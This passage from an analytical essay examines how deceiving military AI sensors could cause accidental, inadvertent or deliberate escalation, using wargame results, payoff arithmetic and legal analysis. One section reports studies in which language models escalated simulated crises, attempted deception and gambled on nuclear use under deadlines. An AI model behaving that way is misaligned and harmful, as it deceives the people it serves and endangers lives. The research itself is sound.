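Accidental escalation begins when interference causes a failure nobody foresaw. Suppose an attacker feeds false radar echoes to a coastal battery to make it lose track of a convoy. The battery shares its data with a second battery, whose developers never tested its software on such echoes. The software misclassifies them as incoming missiles, and the second battery fires. Neither side wanted this, and the attacker may not have known the batteries were connected.

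Inadvertent escalation, in which governments' deliberate moves produce a crisis that none of them wanted, begins when bad information reaches decision-makers. Suppose a state hides some of its missile launchers from an opponent's satellites. The opponent's software detects fewer launchers than expected and reports that several have left their base. The opponent's leaders conclude that an attack is coming and disperse their own missiles, which the first state takes for preparation to strike.

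An attack on sensing can lead to deliberate escalation even if it causes no malfunction. Suppose engineers discover that someone has altered the software that screens missile warnings, though the software has not yet given a false warning. The country's leaders can't tell what else the intruder has altered, or whether their missiles would launch when ordered. If war looks imminent, they may decide to use their weapons while they still can.

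Tests of the deceived system would not reveal this last danger, because even an attacker who could predict exactly what the software will do might misjudge how its owners will react when they find out.

CSET sees a dilemma behind all three pathways. Militaries adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but then become unsure whether the AI is working. The pathways are plausible hypotheses about how technical failures and frightened people might interact, but they don't indicate how often this would happen.

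### Why damage may matter more than AI

Kunertova concludes that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, and that AI involvement makes little difference. Her evidence comes from interviews with experts and an off-the-record workshop in Washington. The participants discussed a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by many AI-enabled drones, and ranked seven possible responses.

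| Response | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy and electronic warfare | Came first, often together |
| Conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and laser or microwave weapons | Came next |
| Economic sanctions | Useful only in the medium term |
| A nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with its electromagnetic pulse | Most escalatory, and unacceptable over NATO territory |

*Electronic warfare* includes jamming an opponent's signals and imitating them, which is called *spoofing*. Its place at the top of the list suggests that these experts consider interfering with sensors and communications fairly safe.

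However, it isn't clear what the ranking measures. Kunertova writes that participants ranked the responses by their potential for escalation, but she also calls the top two the "most preferred", and a government might prefer a response for other reasons. She gives no vote counts. The drones in the scenario were already attacking, so participants were choosing a reply to an act of war. The ranking doesn't show how a government would react if it discovered in peacetime that another state had deceived its targeting software.

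Kunertova and CSET agree on more than their main conclusions suggest. She accepts that if a military unit depends on AI to operate, a successful attack on that AI may justify a stronger response than the usual exchange of cyberattacks. She also expects that losing up-to-date information during a crisis makes misperception and inadvertent escalation more likely. Both accounts therefore imply that an attacker should consider what the opponent uses the system for. Confusing a government's missile warning system may frighten it in a way that confusing the software that schedules its truck repairs is unlikely to.

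They also share a concern that the cause of a failure may be hidden. Kunertova notes that complex AI systems fail on their own, which makes foreign interference hard to tell from malfunction. A state may blame a malfunction on a country that did nothing and retaliate, or dismiss an attack as a malfunction and keep trusting falsified data. A covert attacker can't correct either mistake without admitting the attack.

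### A wargame about vulnerable nuclear forces

One large wargame has indirectly tested the fear that a vulnerable state will strike first. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams each act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in two crises over a disputed region. The opponent had incited an uprising there in the milder crisis, and in the more severe one it had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

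Some teams learned that their opponent had a cyberattack that would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned that they had such an attack themselves, that both sides had one, or that neither did.

| Who had the cyberattack | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, milder crisis | Teams that used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
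| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the opponent | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

The teams that faced a cyberattack and had none of their own never used nuclear weapons, though they should have used them most often if vulnerability drove states to strike first. Of the players on those teams, 60 percent in the milder crisis and 48 percent in the severe one thought the vulnerability had led to more restraint with nuclear weapons.

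Teams that had a cyberattack were more aggressive. In the severe crisis, 82 percent of teams with a one-sided advantage used the cyberattack, as did 92 percent of those that were also vulnerable to one. About 30 percent of the teams without a cyberattack wrote one into their plans anyway. The briefings included the same warnings about how long the effects of either side's attack would last, but players tended to trust their own attack more than they feared the opponent's. Of the 43 teams that explicitly planned to disable the opponent's nuclear forces, 19 combined the cyberattack with attacks by other means, and only 4 planned to use other means alone.

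As a side effect of their restraint, many of the vulnerable teams made an accidental nuclear launch more likely. They gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or automated the launch, so that a cyberattack could not block it. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its command system, even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

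The results count against CSET's deliberate pathway but may not apply to deceived sensors. The cyberattack in the game would have stopped the victim's weapons from working, and some players said they held back because they doubted their weapons would launch. A state with falsified warning data can still launch, so it would lack that reason for restraint. The teams also had no live opponent, and only 9 percent of those that played the severe crisis, at most ten teams, used nuclear weapons. The difference between 21 and 11 percent could easily be chance.

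Schneider's later article treats manipulated data as the most dangerous kind of cyberattack on nuclear forces. A single falsified sensor should do little harm, because software can check its data against many other sensors and discard it. False data in a hub that combines the sensors' data is worse, because operators who discover it may stop trusting anything the hub produces. If their forces are on high alert, the confusion could lead to an accidental launch. No experiment directly supports this part of her argument.

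### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues had language models, instead of human players, act as the leaders of rival countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the models responded to one another by choosing from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All five models escalated at first, none later calmed the crisis, and their decisions to escalate followed no predictable pattern. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

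The behavior of more recent models also varies by model and situation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models played the leaders in nuclear crises, predicted each other's moves and attempted deception. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient in scenarios without a fixed end, but gambled on nuclear weapons when it faced a deadline. If human leaders or their software behave the same way, an attack on sensors is most dangerous when the opponent believes it has little time left.

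An attacker can learn little about deceived sensors from these simulations. The players in *AI Arms and Influence* could mislead each other through their words and moves, which is different from falsifying a player's data. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* does give a reason for concern: a language model can't determine by itself whether its information is true or whether something important is missing.

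A more useful experiment would run the same crisis with accurate reports, falsified reports and no reports, and compare how often the players struck first. The human wargame didn't make this comparison either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that nobody yet has a method for verifying that an advanced language model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

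### False alarms without an attacker

Neither Kunertova nor Schneider describes a documented case of a manipulated AI system starting an escalation between states, and there may be none on the public record. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because few militaries have relied on AI systems for long and a government might well keep an incident secret.

The real events closest to an attack on sensing involved accidents and ambiguous information. CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023) lists three. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. In March 2022, an Indian missile landed in Pakistan, and India called the launch an accident. Later that year, a missile exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów while Russia was bombarding Ukraine, and for a time outside observers were not sure whose it was.

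None of these events led to a war. Schneider reads the historical record as showing that people are, if anything, too cautious about nuclear false alarms. But the record contains few cases, and if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, hardly anyone would be left to study it. Also, no opponent designed these alarms to be believed. An attacker who chose what the warning system reported, and when, could make a false alarm much more convincing.

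### When a small risk outweighs a likely gain

The armed machine from the earlier payoff example can show how small the risk of escalation has to be. Suppose the machine now stands on a disputed border. The attacker still gains 1 if it withdraws, but an engagement could start a war, so the attacker puts the cost of one at 100. The attack makes the machine withdraw 80 percent of the time and engage with probability q. Otherwise the machine holds its position, which is worth nothing to either side. The attacker's average payoff is

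0.8 × 1 − 100q

This reaches zero when q is 0.8 percent. If an engagement is more likely than that, the attack leaves the attacker worse off on average, even though it works four times out of five.

Even if none of the 375 test runs described earlier led to escalation, that result would support only the claim that the attack breaks even in the worst case. Doubts about the stand-in system raised the estimated escalation risk to 2.7 percent earlier, and at that risk the average payoff falls to −1.9.

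The cost of 100 is itself a guess about escalation. An engagement that stays local might cost the attacker 4, as in the original example, while one that starts a war might cost 964. If one engagement in ten starts a war, the average cost is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 964 = 100

The limit on q changes sharply with the chance of war.

| Chance that an engagement starts a war | Average cost of an engagement | Highest q at which the attack breaks even |
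|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 13.6 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 484 | 0.17% |

If governments respond to damage and casualties, as Kunertova concludes, an engagement that destroys an empty vehicle belongs near the top of the table's first column, and one that kills soldiers belongs further down. An attacker who can't tell which of these the machine would cause is uncertain about the limit by a factor of about 30, however well the machine has been tested.

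### What can stop an error before a weapon fires

A false reading doesn't have to lead to a shot. Suppose the machine's software decides to fire in 5 percent of attacks. The table shows what might happen next, assuming a loss of 100 and an 80 percent chance that the attack still makes the machine withdraw.

| After the software decides to fire | Chance of an engagement | Attacker's average payoff |
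|---|---:|---:|
| The machine fires at once | 5% | −4.2 |
| An operator with independent information stops nine errors in ten | 0.5% | +0.3 |
| An operator who sees only the false picture stops half | 2.5% | −1.7 |
| The same operator waits, and new information reveals four-fifths of the remaining errors | 0.5% | +0.3 |
| The machine fires at once, but has someone in range only a quarter of the time | 1.25% | −0.45 |

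Human approval helps most when the operator has information that the attacker hasn't tampered with. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that when a system acts unless a person intervenes, supervision breaks down in realistic conditions because decision times are short and people tend to accept what a machine recommends (*automation bias*). *AI and International Security* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that people who misunderstand a system's limits may rely on it too much or too little, and that either mistake can contribute to escalation. The experts Kunertova consulted rated people as the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power.

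Delay is useful only if better information arrives in the meantime. A military can expose a false radar picture by phoning a border post, but not by waiting for the next image from the same deceived radar. Delay also gives false information time to spread beyond the military. Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers a crisis in which people can't tell whether an inflammatory video is genuine. By the time experts disprove it, public anger may have made it hard for leaders to back down.

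Location affects both how likely a machine is to open fire and how much harm it does. A machine in an empty desert may have nothing to shoot at, and one that fires into open sea may harm nobody. The same error is more likely to kill someone near foreign soldiers. Participants in Kunertova's workshop also considered the presence of an opponent's troops nearby more escalatory than an attack by a swarm of AI-powered drones.

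A system with no authority to fire can't directly cause an engagement, so CSET's accidental pathway doesn't apply to it. But it can still give a false warning to someone who has that authority. Deceiving an unarmed warning system may therefore be more dangerous than deceiving an armed sentry, because the warning system's reports reach people who control far more powerful weapons.

The most useful warning from the wargame is that the opponent, who chooses nearly all these safeguards, may remove them in response to the attack. If the opponent lets the machine fire without approval after learning that someone can interfere with its command system, the attacker's average payoff in the example drops from +0.3 to −4.2. Kunertova recommends that NATO agree in advance on what will trigger a response and delegate authority to commanders, because waiting for a decision could also be dangerous. She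 doesn't suggest delegating nuclear launches, but any such delegation gives senior leaders less chance to catch an error.

### Who is responsible for a deceived weapon's victims

An attacker may accept a risk that falls on other people. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, asks who is responsible under international humanitarian law (the law of war) when a countermeasure makes an enemy's AI system harm civilians.

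Armies have long used smokescreens, jammers and camouflage, and the law generally permits them as ruses. But it forbids some forms of deception, such as *perfidy*, which abuses an enemy's trust in legal protection. Even when an enemy uses countermeasures, a weapon's user must still distinguish civilians from military targets and take precautions to protect civilians.

The law is also fairly clear when someone seizes control of a weapon. A hacker who takes over an enemy drone and fires it is carrying out an attack, and has all the duties of an attacker. Misleading a weapon that its owner still controls is harder to classify. In Kwik's example, soldiers fighting near a busy market use a pattern that makes an enemy autonomous weapon mistake handbags for rifles, so it fires at shoppers instead of the soldiers. The soldiers influence where the weapon fires without taking control of it.

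Kwik proposes that the countermeasure should count as an attack if the harm was foreseeable, and that the main responsibility for precautions should then pass from the weapon's user to the side that deceived the weapon. Without a rule like this, he warns, each side could call the other the attacker and deny responsibility for the deaths.

The handbag pattern is easy to judge under this proposal, because its purpose is to redirect fire at the shoppers. Dummy guns on an empty firing range are also easy, because they draw fire to a place with no civilians. Paint that hides military trucks on a shared road is harder to judge, because it isn't meant to direct fire at anyone, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that it could lead a drone to strike more civilian trucks. Whether the military trucks' owner could foresee this depends on how much they know about the drone.

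Testing can therefore have legal consequences. If an attacker tries a manipulation 375 times on a stand-in and the stand-in fires at civilians in three of the runs, the attacker can hardly call such harm unforeseeable. A rule based only on what the attacker actually knew would reward those who never tested, so it would work better to base the rule on what a careful attacker would have found out. Kwik's proposal is one scholar's reading of the law, and he notes that most earlier work focused on the weapon's user and paid little attention to the side that interferes with the weapon.

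### The case for attacking sensors

Attacking sensors may still be the least violent option. Bombing a radar station usually kills the people who work there, but jamming it may hurt nobody, and the radar works again when the jamming stops. Kunertova writes that electronic warfare can have reversible, nonlethal effects. She also cites research finding that attacks on large drones are less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. Schneider reviewed past cyber operations, wargames and surveys, and found little evidence that cyberattacks make crises more violent and some evidence that they can stabilise them.

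Whether attacking the machine's sensors is a good choice depends on what the attacker would otherwise do. Suppose a missile strike on the border post would have a 95 percent chance of removing the machine and a 10 percent chance of starting a fight, which has a payoff of −100. The strike's average payoff is 0.95 − 10, or about −9. The sensor attack, with an engagement rate of 2.7 percent, has an average payoff of −1.9. It is much better than the strike if the attacker would otherwise certainly strike, but both are mistakes if the attacker could leave the post alone.

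People can also misuse the argument. Many players in the wargame called the cyberattack a "less escalatory" option, and having that option seemed to encourage them to also plan attacks by other means. A cyberattack that looks safe on its own may therefore make the whole campaign more dangerous.

The risk of escalation also depends on whether the attacker blinds the sensor or deceives it. Operators usually know when their radar is jammed and can switch to a fallback, but if it is deceived, they may act on false readings. Stopping the deception restores the radar, but it can't call back a missile they have already fired, and they may distrust the radar for months. Jamming is therefore usually the more cautious choice, except against a system that warns of nuclear attack. If that system stops working during a crisis, its owner may take the outage as the first stage of an attack.

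### Four approaches to limiting such attacks

Governments could protect certain systems from attack, announce their interference, restrict themselves to reversible methods, or set no special limits. A government could combine the first three.

| Approach | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave warning and nuclear systems alone | Avoids the errors with the highest possible cost | Many systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces |
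| Give prior notice | Helps the opponent to recognise interference for what it is | Notice defeats most deception |
| Use only reversible methods | Limits direct damage | A response to the interference may be irreversible |
| Set no special limits | Keeps every military option open | Depends on the attacker's own estimate of the risk |

CSET recommends that the United States commit to restraint in targeting AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant, and encourage China to take similar precautions. Warning and nuclear command systems are the clearest examples. According to Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, restraint may fail even when a government intends it, because the American way of fighting a conventional war makes attacks on an opponent's nuclear command system more likely, and some nuclear doctrines now leave that system less able to absorb damage. Schneider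 adds that countries increasingly use the same sensors for nuclear warning and conventional fighting. An attacker who means to blind only a country's tanks may also affect its missile warning.

The wargame suggests that restraint would be unpopular too. Most teams that could launch a cyberattack on nuclear command did so once the crisis became severe, and Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer warn that a norm against such attacks may be difficult to reach. A state also can't readily check whether its opponent is observing the norm. Schneider and her colleagues suggest that states also make their own networks harder to disable, so that attackers are less confident of success. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses that covert access to nuclear command systems is already extremely hard to get. This makes a successful attack less likely, but an opponent who discovers a failed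 attempt could still have the doubts that CSET describes.

Prior notice suits jamming better than deception. If a navy announces that it will jam radars in a certain area during an exercise, ships can expect their radars to fail there. A decoy is unlikely to work if it is announced, but governments can still say in general terms which systems they regard as off limits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recommends *confidence-building measures*, the kind of agreements Cold War rivals used to avoid wars neither wanted, but describes them as "not a panacea".

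Kunertova recommends that NATO warn that interfering with its decision-making software could have serious consequences, without stating exactly what would trigger them. She also recommends keeping the design of sensitive AI systems secret, so that attackers can't estimate the consequences of an attack. This might deter a cautious attacker, but an overconfident one may ignore the uncertainty, as many of the wargame's players did, and would know even less about what the deceived system might do because of the secrecy.

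The best argument against special limits is that governments already have rules for proportionate responses and, if Kunertova is right, react to damage and not to the technology that caused it. This argument is reasonable for most battlefield systems, because the two sides are already fighting, errors are usually local, and a ban on deceiving sensors would outlaw camouflage. The argument is much weaker for nuclear warning. If a mistake could do 100,000 times as much harm as the attack would do good, the break-even rate of mistakes for an attack that works 80 percent of the time is 0.0008 percent. Showing that the real rate is no higher would take about 375,000 test runs without a mistake, on a faithful copy of the opponent's system and of the people who rely on it.
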